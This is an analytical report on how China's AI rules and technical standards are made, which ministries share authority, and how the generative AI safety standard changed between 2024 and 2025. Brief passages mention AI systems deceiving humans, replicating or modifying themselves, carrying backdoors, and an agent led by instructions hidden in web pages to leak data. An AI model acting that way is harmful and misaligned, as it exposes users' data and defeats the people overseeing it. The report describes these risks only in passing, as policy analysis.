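# How fragmented ministerial standard-setting shapes China's AI safety governance

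## How China makes standards and AI rules

China regulates artificial intelligence through general laws on data and cybersecurity, regulations on particular kinds of AI service, and a large body of technical standards, rather than through a single AI law. The regulations mostly state broad duties, and the standards supply the detail. For example, Article 7 of the 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers to improve the quality, accuracy and diversity of their training data, but sets no required levels or method of checking. A national standard on the security of training data is meant to fill that gap. SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024) matches this standard and several others to the articles they help implement, including those on data annotation, security assessment and the labelling of AI-generated content. SESEC (Seconded European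 Standardization Expert in China) is a project that the European Commission and European standards bodies co-finance to follow Chinese standardisation. Sixteen months after the measures took effect, it concluded that there were still too few technical standards to support them.

### The binding rules

China has issued its AI regulations one at a time. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write rules for particular technologies or uses that worry them, building on existing cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. The first of these rules, on recommendation algorithms, dates from the end of 2021.

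The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has led work on most of China's AI rules. The CAC is both the internet regulator and a Communist Party body, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and standards documents often use the second name. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which promotes AI in manufacturing and telecoms, has a larger role in the rules on ethics review.

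| In force | Rule | Lead author | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | CAC | Filing (registration with the CAC) for algorithms that can sway public opinion; users may opt out of personalised recommendations |
| January 2023 | Provisions on deep synthesis (deepfakes and similar media) | CAC | Real-name checks on users; marking of synthetic content |
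| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI services | CAC, with six other departments | Lawful training data; complaint channels; security assessment and filing for services that can sway public opinion |
| September 2025 | Measures on labelling AI-generated content | CAC | Visible labels and hidden metadata, with the technical details in a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025 |
| January 2026 | Cybersecurity Law, new Article 20 | National legislature | State support for AI, ethics and risk prevention; no detailed duties for companies |
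| March 2026 | Trial measures on AI ethics review | MIIT, with other departments | Internal ethics committees; outside experts for some high-risk work |
| July 2026 | Interim measures on human-like AI companions | CAC | Disclosure that the companion is an AI; safeguards against emotional dependence; protection of minors |

China does not look close to passing a general AI law. The NPC Standing Committee (2026), which passes most Chinese laws between the annual sessions of the National People's Congress, lists 15 bills carried over from earlier sessions and 19 for first reading in its work plan for the year. None concerns AI. The "healthy development" of AI appears further down, among topics for the responsible bodies to continue researching and drafting, with deliberation to follow if circumstances suit. Legal 500 notes that no official draft has appeared, although two groups of scholars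 have published their own, one of which would create a dedicated AI regulator and license high-risk AI activities. In the meantime, regulators who want precise requirements have to put them in standards.

### Types of standard

The NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), the Standardization Law, governs how China makes standards. The law dates from 1988, and the legislature rewrote it in 2017. NPC Observer, a site that tracks the legislature, lists the 2017 text as current in *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*, and the work plan for 2026 includes no revision.

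Article 2 defines standards as technical requirements that need to be uniform in agriculture, industry, services or social programmes. It lists five kinds, the first of which, national standards, can be mandatory or recommended. The most important bodies for issuing them are the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which regulates competition and consumer protection, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which sits under SAMR and manages the national standards system.

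| Type | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council (China's cabinet), or the SAC on its authority | No one may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails it |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The SAC | Voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract relies on it |
| Sector standard (YD/T for telecoms, JR/T for finance, and others) | The ministry in charge of the industry, which files it with the SAC | Recommended |
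| Local standard | Provincial standards authorities, and some cities with provincial approval | Recommended |
| Association standard | Industry associations, learned societies and technology alliances | Members adopt it by agreement; others may choose to use it |
| Enterprise standard | A company, alone or with others | The company answers for meeting the standard it has declared |

Article 2 of SESEC's *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017) distinguishes the force of the two types: compliance with a mandatory standard is compulsory, while the state only encourages people to use a recommended one. Article 10 reserves mandatory standards for requirements that protect health, life and property, national security or the environment, or that meet "the basic needs of economic and social management", a phrase that could cover a great deal of AI regulation.

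Mandatory standards are generally national, so neither a ministry nor a province can make its own standard compulsory by calling it mandatory. The final paragraph of Article 10 of the Standardization Law allows exceptions where other laws, administrative regulations or State Council decisions provide for them. Before the law was revised in 2017, more bodies could issue mandatory standards, and the resulting problems were one of the official reasons for the revision. Tian Shihong (2017), then head of the SAC, explained the draft to the Standing Committee in *关于《中华人民共和国标准化法（修订草案）》的说明*. He said that scattered bodies had been setting mandatory standards over too wide a range, and that the standards overlapped, repeated and contradicted one another. The Chinese government had therefore identified fragmented standard-setting as a problem, and legislated against it, well before it wrote any rules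 for generative AI.

SAMR later restricted the use of sector standards too. Under its *行业标准管理办法* (2023), the measures on sector standards in force since June 2024, a ministry should not issue a sector standard where a recommended national standard already exists, or for technical requirements that cut across ministries or industries. It also may not use a sector standard to create licences or to decide which body supervises whom. On paper, this leaves little room for ministries to write competing sector standards on general-purpose AI, though the line between a telecoms requirement and a cross-industry one is not always clear.

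Article 21 forbids recommended, association and enterprise standards from setting lower requirements than the relevant mandatory standard. Companies must also disclose which standards they follow, and under Article 36 they face civil liability if their products fall short of the standards they disclosed.

Chinese legal scholars carefully distinguish standards from law. In *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard*, Chen and Liu (2024) argue that even a mandatory standard is only a set of technical requirements, and is binding only because the law requires people to follow it.

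Some influential texts have a lower status than anything in the table. A standards committee can issue its own technical document, often as a first step toward a national standard. The best-known AI example is the 2024 document on basic security requirements for generative AI services, which later became the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025. The SAC can also publish guidance documents, coded GB/Z, for technologies still under development.

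### The committees that do the drafting

The SAC sets up technical committees of officials, researchers and companies to write standards, rather than writing them itself. Each committee has a subject and a secretariat. *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024), a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, maps the committees that work on AI, two of which matter most.

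The national cybersecurity committee, TC260, works under the guidance of the CAC and is the main author of AI safety standards. In March 2026 it gained a working group on AI safety and security, WG9. The national information technology committee, TC28, has an AI subcommittee, SC42, which deals more with the technology itself, such as machine learning systems and data labelling. Zhu found that both committees have their secretariats at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), an MIIT institute. The committee that writes standards for the CAC's rules therefore has its office staff in another ministry's institute. The two ministries also share some experts, despite any rivalry between them.

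MIIT also has its own channels for developing standards. Its AI standardisation committee, MIIT/TC1, dates from the end of 2024 and prepares sector standards for the industries the ministry oversees. The China Communications Standards Association, whose members include telecoms operators, equipment makers and research institutes, drafts telecoms sector standards and also publishes association standards.

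Zhu describes the system as "enterprise-led" and "state-guided", because companies and research institutes do most of the drafting and the state sets the plans and publishes the finished standards. That seems a fair description of the recommended AI standards Zhu looked at. It fits less well with a mandatory standard on AI agents that the SAC approved as a project in 2026. The initial drafters of that standard are a state-owned telecoms operator, CESI and the national computer emergency response centre.

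### From proposal to entry into force

Two sets of SAMR measures detail the procedure outlined in the law. SAMR's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020) covers mandatory national standards. The general measures, available in English in SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022), cover all national standards, but the 2020 measures prevail where the two differ. For mandatory standards, a ministry handles the work from proposal to final draft, and the SAC decides whether the project may start and whether the text may be released. For recommended standards, a technical committee does the work and answers to the SAC.

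Anyone may suggest a national standard, including companies and individual citizens. A formal application for a mandatory standard must come from a ministry, which first has to consult other ministries and find out what companies, consumers and researchers need. The application has to name the department that will enforce the standard and the law or regulation that allows it to act against violations. A ministry without such a legal basis cannot properly start a mandatory standard. For a recommended standard, the technical committee prepares the application and a ministry or industry association reviews it before it goes to the SAC.

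In both routes, the SAC decides whether to approve a project. It checks the proposal against existing standards and, in the mandatory route, against the purposes in Article 10. It normally invites public comment for at least 30 days. If it approves the project, it issues a plan with a deadline. When a mandatory project involves several ministries, the plan also names one to lead the drafting.

The SAC (2026) issued one such plan on 27 June 2026, for 29 mandatory standards. The first standard on the list is "Basic security requirements for AI agent applications", which covers AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The CAC, listed under its Party name, is the responsible department, TC260 is the committee in charge, and the drafters have 18 months. It is the only standard in the batch with a planned English version. MIIT is responsible for 21 of the others, all revisions of safety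 standards for machinery and industrial equipment such as milling machines, air compressors and farm trailers, the kind of products around which the standards system developed.

At the drafting stage, a recommended standard must go to a technical committee, which drafts it through a working group that should represent the interests involved. For a mandatory standard, the ministry may give the job to a committee, as the CAC did with agents, but must form an expert group if no suitable committee exists. Every technical requirement in a mandatory standard must be compulsory and verifiable. This is difficult for AI because many of the properties regulators want, such as fairness or controllability, have no settled test. The drafters also write an explanation that compares the text with foreign and international standards, describes how they handled serious disagreements, and suggests how long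 companies will need to adapt.

The draft then goes out for public comment, generally for at least 60 days. For a mandatory standard, the ministry can shorten this to about 30 days in an emergency. The ministry must also write to the other departments concerned, including whichever one will enforce the standard. If a mandatory draft departs from international standards and would significantly affect trade, the SAC notifies the World Trade Organization and passes any comments back to the ministry. If the technical requirements change in a major way, the draft goes out for comment again.

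Technical review takes place at a meeting, and the drafters may not serve as reviewers. The technical committee normally reviews the draft, or a group of at least 15 experts if there is no committee. Under the general measures, they should seek consensus, and if they vote, approval requires three-quarters of the votes. For mandatory standards, reviewers must consider, among other things, whether the text fits with other mandatory standards.

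After the review, the ministry sends a mandatory standard to the SAC for approval and numbering. If several ministries drafted it together, the lead ministry must first get the others' agreement, so any one of them can hold it up. The SAC checks that the procedure was followed and that the standard fits existing law and standards, then approves and issues it under powers delegated by the State Council. For a recommended standard, the committee submits the text through a ministry or industry association to the SAC, which approves it on its own authority.

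Standards are then published on a national online platform. The SAC must post the full text of a mandatory standard there, free of charge, within 20 days. Under the law, the state need only promote free access to recommended standards. A new standard takes effect after a transition period, during which companies may follow either the old standard or the new one. The old standard lapses on the day the new one takes effect, and the new one should be reviewed again within about five years.

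A mandatory standard generally has to go from project plan to submission for approval within 24 months, and a recommended one within 18. Extensions can add up to 12 and six months respectively. The *国家标准化发展纲要*, the standardisation outline issued by the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, aimed to bring the average time for a national standard below 18 months by 2025. Even 18 months is slow compared with how quickly AI products change. This helps explain the appeal of technical documents, which a committee can issue without going through the whole sequence.

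The procedure also covers disputes between ministries. The SAC first tries to negotiate a settlement. If that fails, the dispute goes to a State Council coordination mechanism, which for mandatory standards is a joint conference of the ministries.

### The 2024 guidelines and the number of standards

In June 2024, MIIT, the CAC's Party office, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the SAC jointly issued the main plan for what AI standards should cover. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025). The plan's targets for 2026 were more than 50 new national and sector standards, over 1,000 companies helping to promote and apply standards, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards.

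The guidelines sort AI standards into seven parts:

- general foundations, such as terminology and testing
- supporting infrastructure, including chips and data
- key technologies, from large models to agents
- products and services
- uses in manufacturing
- uses in other industries
- safety and governance

Two of the plan's 38 numbered entries cover safety and governance, but both are broad. The safety entry covers data, algorithms, models, networks, testing and content labelling across a system's whole life, and the governance entry covers robustness, traceability, fairness and ethical review. Still, the plan is mainly industrial, and its stated purpose is to support the growth of the AI industry.

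Progress against the target is hard to judge from the published totals. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (Xinhua, 2026) attributes the figure of nearly 200 to Xin Guobin, a vice minister of MIIT, who gave it at a press conference on 26 August 2026. The report gives no starting date or breakdown by type or subject, so the figure cannot be compared directly with the target of 50 *new* standards. Legal 500 reports that the SAC issued 27 AI-related national standards in 2025. On safety, SESEC reported at the end of 2024 that TC260's plan contained 43 projects, some under way and others only proposed. It seems likely that the 2024 target has been met, and equally likely that safety standards are a minority of the nearly 200.

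### Safety and security as one word

Which Chinese standards count as safety standards depends partly on translation. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm), as CSET's translators explain in a note. They translate it as "safety", "security" or both, as each passage seems to require. TC260's main policy document on AI risk is called the "AI Safety Governance Framework" in Legal 500's guide but the "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" in SESEC's report.

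In Chinese AI rules, *anquan* also covers political content. Zhu lists the five main risks in TC260's 2024 document on generative AI, which apply to both training data and generated content. The first is violating core socialist values. The others are discrimination, breaches of commercial law, infringement of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of particular services such as medical information or psychological counselling. A model that passes an *anquan* assessment under such a document has therefore met political requirements as well as ones that a foreign engineer would recognise as safety requirements, and a single overall result would not show how it did on each.

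## What fragmentation means here, and whether the ministries compete

Writers on Chinese AI governance often call it fragmented, but they do not all mean the same thing. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues) uses "fragmented laws" for the existing and proposed AI provisions in statutes on subjects as different as crime, road traffic and academic degrees. Political scientists usually mean a divided bureaucracy. Fragmentation can also mean standards that contradict one another, which was part of the SAC head's complaint about mandatory standards in 2017. A country can have any one of these problems without the others.

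### Four meanings of "fragmented"

Standards can differ in legal force even when authorities are not competing. The standard on labelling AI-generated content is mandatory, while the one on basic security for generative AI services is only recommended, yet both support rules that the CAC led. A single regulator may think that one set of requirements is ready to become compulsory and another is not.

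Requirements can also differ between sectors. Wang and colleagues compare self-driving cars with AI in finance, two fields where regulators have used pilot projects and local experiments before moving toward national standards. Separate rules for different sectors don't necessarily conflict. A car that misses a pedestrian and a lending model that discriminates fail in different ways, so even a single AI regulator would probably test them differently.

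Several departments can divide authority under a single set of rules. Seven departments jointly issued the 2023 measures on generative AI, and under Article 16 each must manage these services within its own field. Companies may therefore answer to several departments under the same measures.

The content itself can be contradictory or missing. China's rules on human-like AI companions took effect in July 2026, but the mandatory standard meant to accompany them was still unfinished. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), the drafting group's leaders expected approval in April 2027. Divided authority does not seem to explain this gap, because the CAC led the work on the rules and guides the committee that is writing the standard.

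### The claim, premise by premise

The claim that fragmentation weakens AI safety in China is mainly about divided authority and its effect on content. It rests on four premises:

1. Technical standards contain much of what developers must do for safety.
2. Several bodies share authority over those standards.
3. This sharing causes overlapping requirements, delays or gaps.
4. A single framework law would produce better results.

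Each premise could be wrong independently. For example, if officials judged filings mainly by their own criteria, contradictions among the published standards would matter less than they seem to.

The causal premise is the hardest to establish, because a single body can also produce overlap and delay. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, reports that some companies had to complete more than five filings for one app, each for a different algorithm and all with the CAC's own registry. The CAC also produced overlapping rules largely on its own. It finalised its rules on deep synthesis five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, found them insufficient, and by April 2023 had drafted new rules for almost the same set of applications. The drafters of the companion standard now have to revise it significantly to match the final measures, which only came out in April 2026.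 Blaming divided authority for an overlap or a delay therefore requires some reason to think a single authority would have avoided it.

A framework law does not necessarily create a single authority, which complicates the comparison with fragmented standard-setting. Such a law can leave enforcement to several ministries, and it usually needs technical standards as well.

The argument does not assume that the ministries are rivals. Ministries on good terms could still leave a gap because each expected another to fill it. Competing ministries might cover the same risk twice, which is wasteful but not obviously less safe. Rivalry matters mainly because it would make the division harder to repair, since better communication can help officials who want to cooperate but does little when they are protecting their own ministry's authority.

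### Fragmented authoritarianism

Political scientists call the combination of a powerful Party and a divided bureaucracy "fragmented authoritarianism." Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed the idea in a 1988 book on Chinese policymaking that drew heavily on the energy sector. Lieberthal's *Introduction* to a 1992 volume of essays on the model links this kind of research to the reforms of the late 1970s, which gave scholars unprecedented access to Chinese government agencies.

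Fragmentation here means that, below the top leadership, no single body has enough authority to carry a policy through alone. Ministries of the same rank cannot give each other orders, so a ministry that needs another's cooperation has to bargain for it or persuade someone higher up to decide. Policy therefore tends to move slowly and in small steps, and the final version usually accommodates the agencies that must implement it. An essay published by the Japan Forum on International Relations contrasts this view with the official one, in which the Party has the central role in every area of government.

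Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, argued that the model still described the rules of policymaking, but that more people could now take part, including officials outside the usual circle, non-governmental organisations and the media. Media coverage also influenced China's first AI rules. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes how a magazine article about food delivery workers caused a public outcry in 2020. The rules on recommendation algorithms had begun with the Party's worries about news feeds, but within a year of the outcry, regulators had added protections for workers.

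Under this model, a ministry that drafts an AI standard would have to bring in other ministries before the standard became final, and change the text to suit them. Agreement would take time, and ministries would defend the areas they already control. Disputes they could not settle would go up to the State Council or a Party commission. The formal procedure for national standards already allows for much of this through joint approvals and a State Council mechanism for disputes.

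Scholars disagree about whether the model still holds under Xi Jinping. The Japan Forum essay notes that some think his reforms have shown its limits, while others would replace it altogether. The political scientist Brødsgaard proposes "integrated fragmentation" as an alternative, which puts more weight on the Party-state that holds the parts together. The model may also fit the CAC less well. Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied energy, where ministries bargain over investment and projects, but the CAC grew out of the Party's propaganda system, where one might expect less open bargaining.

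On the evidence so far, AI rule-making looks closer to the older model than Xi's reputation for control might suggest. Sheehan found that state media had not described Xi as directing the AI rules, and that the rules lacked the uncompromising approach Sheehan associates with Xi's interventions. Xi had set broad goals, such as "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, and mid-level officials, scholars and companies then worked out most of the content.

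### What each body controls and wants

The table draws mainly on two accounts of the Chinese bureaucracy. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* is a guide Sheehan wrote after the American and Chinese governments announced an AI dialogue in May 2026. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* is an early 2024 analysis by Zhang, a legal scholar. The right-hand column is partly inference, since ministries rarely state their interests publicly.

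| Body | What it controls | What it seems to want |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Most binding AI rules; filing and testing before release; guidance of TC260 | Control of online content and, more recently, protection against a wider range of AI risks |
| MIIT | Industrial uses of AI; telecoms and other sector standards; CAICT and other testing bodies | Growth of the AI industry and its use in manufacturing |
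| SAMR and SAC | Approval of national standards; competition and consumer protection | A consistent body of standards; fair conduct by companies |
| NDRC | Economic planning; funding; computing infrastructure; the National Data Administration | Rapid spread of AI through the economy |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research strategy and funding; general supervision of research ethics | Scientific progress and less dependence on foreign technology |
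| Ministry of Public Security | Policing and the law enforcement side of AI rules | Rules that help it prevent and investigate crime |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence; some testing for cyber vulnerabilities | Early control of national security risks |

The CAC has the strongest position in AI regulation. It serves a Party commission that Xi used to chair and that Cai Qi, his chief of staff, now chairs. Zhang describes an ambitious agency that has expanded from online content into data protection, securities offerings and price discrimination. According to Sheehan, its AI work focused on political content for most of the past five years. In roughly the last two, it and the bodies under it have also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. At least at first, the CAC was weak on technical knowledge. When its officials met companies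 to discuss early algorithm filings, they reportedly understood so little of the detail that company staff resorted to metaphors.

MIIT has much of the expertise that the CAC lacked. Its research institute, CAICT, employs technical specialists who have worked closely with the CAC on AI governance. Other bodies under MIIT set industry standards and carry out testing and certification. MIIT is also responsible for the success of the industry it helps regulate. In 2017 it published a three-year plan to develop AI companies, well before China had any binding AI rules.

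SAMR's interest in the AI rules themselves is narrower. It signed the rules on recommendation algorithms, which bar unreasonable price discrimination and anti-competitive practices, but not the rules on deep synthesis or generative AI. It has more influence through the SAC. SAMR's restrictions on sector standards suggest that it wants other ministries to write fewer overlapping standards.

The NDRC is primarily an economic planner. Zhang says it is often called the "mini-State Council", and Sheehan describes it as a "super ministry" with considerable power over funding. It leads the "AI+" plan, the State Council's programme for spreading AI across the economy. The science ministry was probably the main author of China's 2017 AI plan, but its role in domestic regulation is now largely indirect. In 2023 it became the office of a new Party commission on science and technology, and its officials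 have compared it to the White House's science policy office.

Of the two security ministries, only the Ministry of Public Security signed the CAC's three early AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. But the Ministry of State Security has become more vocal in public. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, called for China to quickly set up a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His call does not by itself show that he wants his own ministry to do more of the work.

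These interests clearly differ, and authority over AI is divided. Authority over safety standards is less divided, because the CAC guides the main committee and the SAC approves what it produces. It is harder to tell whether the different interests lead the ministries to compete.

### Evidence of rivalry

The clearest transfer of power came in 2023, when China created the National Data Administration under the NDRC to make data more productive. Sheehan explains that this took some authority over data away from the CAC, which had focused much more on regulating data than on getting economic value from it. The new body's first director, Liu Liehong, was a former CAC official, and Sheehan suggests his appointment may have been a political compromise.

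The change shows that China's leaders saw a tension between controlling data and exploiting it, but it does not show that the CAC resisted. The change also seems to have had little effect on who writes AI safety standards. SESEC reports that in spring 2026, TC260's data security group was still taking up proposals for new AI standards, including one on the data that AI agents process and another on the personal information of AI users.

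Ethics review is a closer case, because the subject is AI itself. The science ministry had led this work for years. Expert committees connected to the ministry published principles for AI governance in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. The ministry also drafted the general policy on research ethics that the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in 2022. But MIIT took the lead on the detailed rules for AI. MIIT and other departments published a draft in August 2025 and issued the final trial measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*.

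The science ministry kept some authority under the measures, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates into English. Under Article 29, the science ministry coordinates and guides the supervision of research ethics nationally, while MIIT, with other departments, is responsible for the ethics of AI. The two ministries and other departments draw up the list of high-risk projects that need outside expert review (Article 21). MIIT has the main authority to interpret the measures, and in May 2026 it announced a pilot programme to put them into practice. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the pilot starts in regions that already have national zones for AI industrial innovation.

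MIIT may have won this role from a weaker ministry. The change may equally be a result of the 2023 reorganisation, which moved the science ministry toward strategy and away from some of its other tasks. Both would look much the same from outside. For safety, it may matter more that a ministry whose job is to promote the AI industry now leads on AI ethics.

The 2023 measures on generative AI are the best evidence that other ministries can change the content of a rule. The CAC alone issued the April draft, which would have required companies to *ensure* that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, and that generated content was true and accurate. Six other departments joined the CAC in issuing the final version in July, which required companies only to *improve* the training data in these respects. The final text also cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress,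 which the science ministry oversees, as one of its legal bases. Zhang sees the science ministry, MIIT and the NDRC as "important countervailing forces" to the CAC's preference for strict regulation.

Fragmented authoritarianism would predict this sequence, but there are other explanations. The Chinese economy was weak in 2023, and officials wanted to restore business confidence. Companies and scholars openly criticised the draft. According to Sheehan, the gap with the United States had also led top leaders to reconsider the balance between control and development. No account of the negotiations between the seven departments has appeared, so we cannot tell how much of the change came from those negotiations. It is also unclear how much the change reduced safety. Sheehan thought the draft's demands on training data might be impossible to meet, in which case officials could have enforced them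 only selectively.

There are smaller signs of competition too. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed over who would own a planned AI safety institute in 2024. Such reports are secondhand, but they fit a common description Sheehan quotes, of Chinese ministries as a "fractious and highly competitive group".

### Evidence of coordination

The signatures that suggest bargaining can also be evidence of cooperation. According to Sheehan, the CAC regularly wrote the drafts of its early regulations, often with help from experts at institutes under MIIT or the science ministry, and then brought in other bodies to sign the final version. This gave those bodies a stake in the rules and the CAC more help with enforcement.

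| Rule | Who issued the draft | Who issued the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2021) | CAC | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, SAMR |
| Deep synthesis (2022) | CAC | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security |
| Generative AI (2023) | CAC | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, the ministries of education, science and public security, and the broadcasting regulator |
| AI ethics review (2026) | MIIT with other departments, including the CAC | MIIT and nine other departments |

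The ethics measures differ from the others because several departments had already signed the draft. Industrial policy may show a similar change. In January 2024, MIIT and six other departments issued a policy on future industries without the CAC, even though many of the technologies in it depended on AI. Two years later, the CAC was listed second among the eight bodies issuing MIIT's plan for AI in manufacturing, according to CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Two documents are not enough to establish a trend, and a signature is weak evidence of how much a ministry contributed, since some may sign with hardly a comment.

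Stronger evidence would be a body with the job of making ministries agree, and the NDRC may be that body. Sheehan reports that after the release of ChatGPT, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the government. China has never announced this role. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group, but he could not confirm it, and he does not know how effective the coordination is. The visible sign of the role is that the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key AI regulations since mid-2023. It did not sign the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis.

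An NDRC coordinator would not be neutral. The NDRC wants AI to spread quickly, and it gained when the CAC lost authority over data. Its role also seems to replace, at least in part, an office in the science ministry that worked with 15 departments and other bodies to carry out the 2017 AI plan. Coordination under the NDRC could reduce conflicts between ministries and still produce weaker safety requirements, if the NDRC settled most disagreements in favour of growth.

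For safety standards specifically, the most relevant evidence is WG9, TC260's working group on AI safety and security. TC260 announced it on 20 March 2026. Until then, a special group on emerging technologies had done most of TC260's AI safety work alongside other subjects, including quantum computing. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI, lists the leaders of the new group. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice-chairs come from:

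- CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, which is under the CAC
- CAICT, which is under MIIT
- the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security
- the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign analysts generally associate with the Ministry of State Security

WG9 began with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, and held its first meeting in Zhuhai on 31 March. Its task is to draft standards, survey the existing ones and propose an overall framework for them. The survey could help find duplicates and gaps.

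This arrangement gives specialists from several ministries a chance to object before a draft reaches formal consultation. It probably makes open conflict less likely, though it could slow the work. But WG9 is part of a committee that the CAC guides, and it has no authority over the sector standards that MIIT's own committee prepares. None of the vice-chairs comes from the NDRC or the science ministry.

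### A division of labour?

Sheehan warns that bureaucratic and personal turf wars in China are "really hard to understand from the outside", and he calls parts of his own account informed speculation. His warning applies to the evidence both for and against competition between the ministries. Outsiders can see who signed a document and who gained a responsibility, but not what officials argued about. They are also more likely to hear of a quarrel than of routine cooperation.

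The ministries plausibly do mostly different jobs rather than compete. In Sheehan's summary, the CAC is the regulator, the NDRC the coordinator and MIIT "tech support". The CAC needs the knowledge of MIIT's institutes, which gain influence by helping to write rules that the CAC will enforce. Yu's (2026) phrase "managed pluralism", from *China's Approach to AI*, would suit this arrangement.

The reaction to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026, is a small example. In February, MIIT warned through its vulnerability database that some versions were insecure. In March, CNCERT warned about malicious plugins and about instructions hidden in web pages that could make the agent leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a popular guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned of misinformation. Nobody seems to have planned a joint campaign,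 and a user who wanted all the advice had to consult three sources. But the warnings, as AI Safety in China describes them, were largely complementary.

The division is less clear where two ministries have a claim to the same systems. MIIT's CAICT runs its own AI safety benchmark, while the CAC's committee writes safety standards. In ethics review, the drafters tried to deal with this overlap. The measures require outside expert review for several kinds of high-risk project, including the development of models that can influence public opinion. Many of the resulting services must also go through the CAC's filing process. Under Article 26, a project can skip the expert review if it is already subject to filing or a similar procedure that includes ethical requirements. This spares companies a second examination, but the thoroughness of the ethics review for some of China's most influential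 AI systems may then depend on how seriously the CAC treats ethics when it examines a filing.

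## Legal force: recommended and mandatory standards compared

Two Chinese AI standards took effect in the autumn of 2025, one mandatory (coded GB) and one recommended (coded GB/T). The mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, covers the labelling of AI-generated content and took effect on 1 September. The recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers the safety of generative AI services and took effect on 1 November. Few developers of public chatbots can ignore the safety standard in practice, because it guides the filing process that services able to sway public opinion must complete.

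### From technical document to national standard

Work on the safety standard began in June 2023, a month before the final version of the generative AI measures it supports, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). Before the standard was finished, TC260 published a technical document on the same subject, first as a draft in October 2023 and then in final form, as TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, 2024) lists 31 types of risk, from incitement to subvert the state to breaches of privacy, and sets numerical tests for training data and model answers.

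The draft national standard, SAMR and the SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), followed in May and kept most of this content. The final text, SAMR and the SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), dates from 25 April 2025. The main changes were:

| Requirement | TC260-003, February 2024 | Draft, May 2024 | Final text, April 2025 |
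|---|---|---|---|
| Build only on foundation models filed with regulators | Yes | No | No |
| Pay attention to long-term risks | Yes | No | No |
| Keep information blocked under Chinese law out of training data | Yes | No | No explicit clause |
| Suspend users after a fixed number of bad inputs | Three in a row or five in a day | Company sets the number | Company sets the number |
| Have three responsible managers sign an in-house assessment | Yes | No | No |
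| Assess the supply chain for chips and software | Yes | Yes | No |
| At least 90% of sampled answers must pass | Requirement | Reference appendix only | Requirement |
| Inspect the model regularly for backdoors | No | No | Yes |
| Safety controls for models running on users' devices | No | No | Yes |

The clause on filed models had the largest commercial effect. Under TC260-003, companies adapting a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) for their own services were to use only models already on file with the regulator. Geopolitechs reports that the AI industry and many experts had questioned this restriction, and interprets its removal as permission to fine-tune open foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3.

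That reading was a little early, because the May text was only a draft and TC260-003 still contained the clause. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, still described TC260-003 as a key reference for companies seeking registration with the CAC. A company that fine-tuned Llama in the summer of 2024 would have had to guess whether officials would apply TC260-003 or the draft meant to replace it.

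A model's filing status still matters without the clause, because apps that directly call a filed model can register with local internet regulators, separately from the national filing process. The requirement has therefore become closer to an incentive. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 435 local registrations and 748 national filings by the end of 2025.

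The sentence on long-term risks called on providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. Its removal is the most important change for extreme risks, but the sentence had little practical force. It was in Chapter 4, and the safety assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8, so no company could have failed the assessment by ignoring it.

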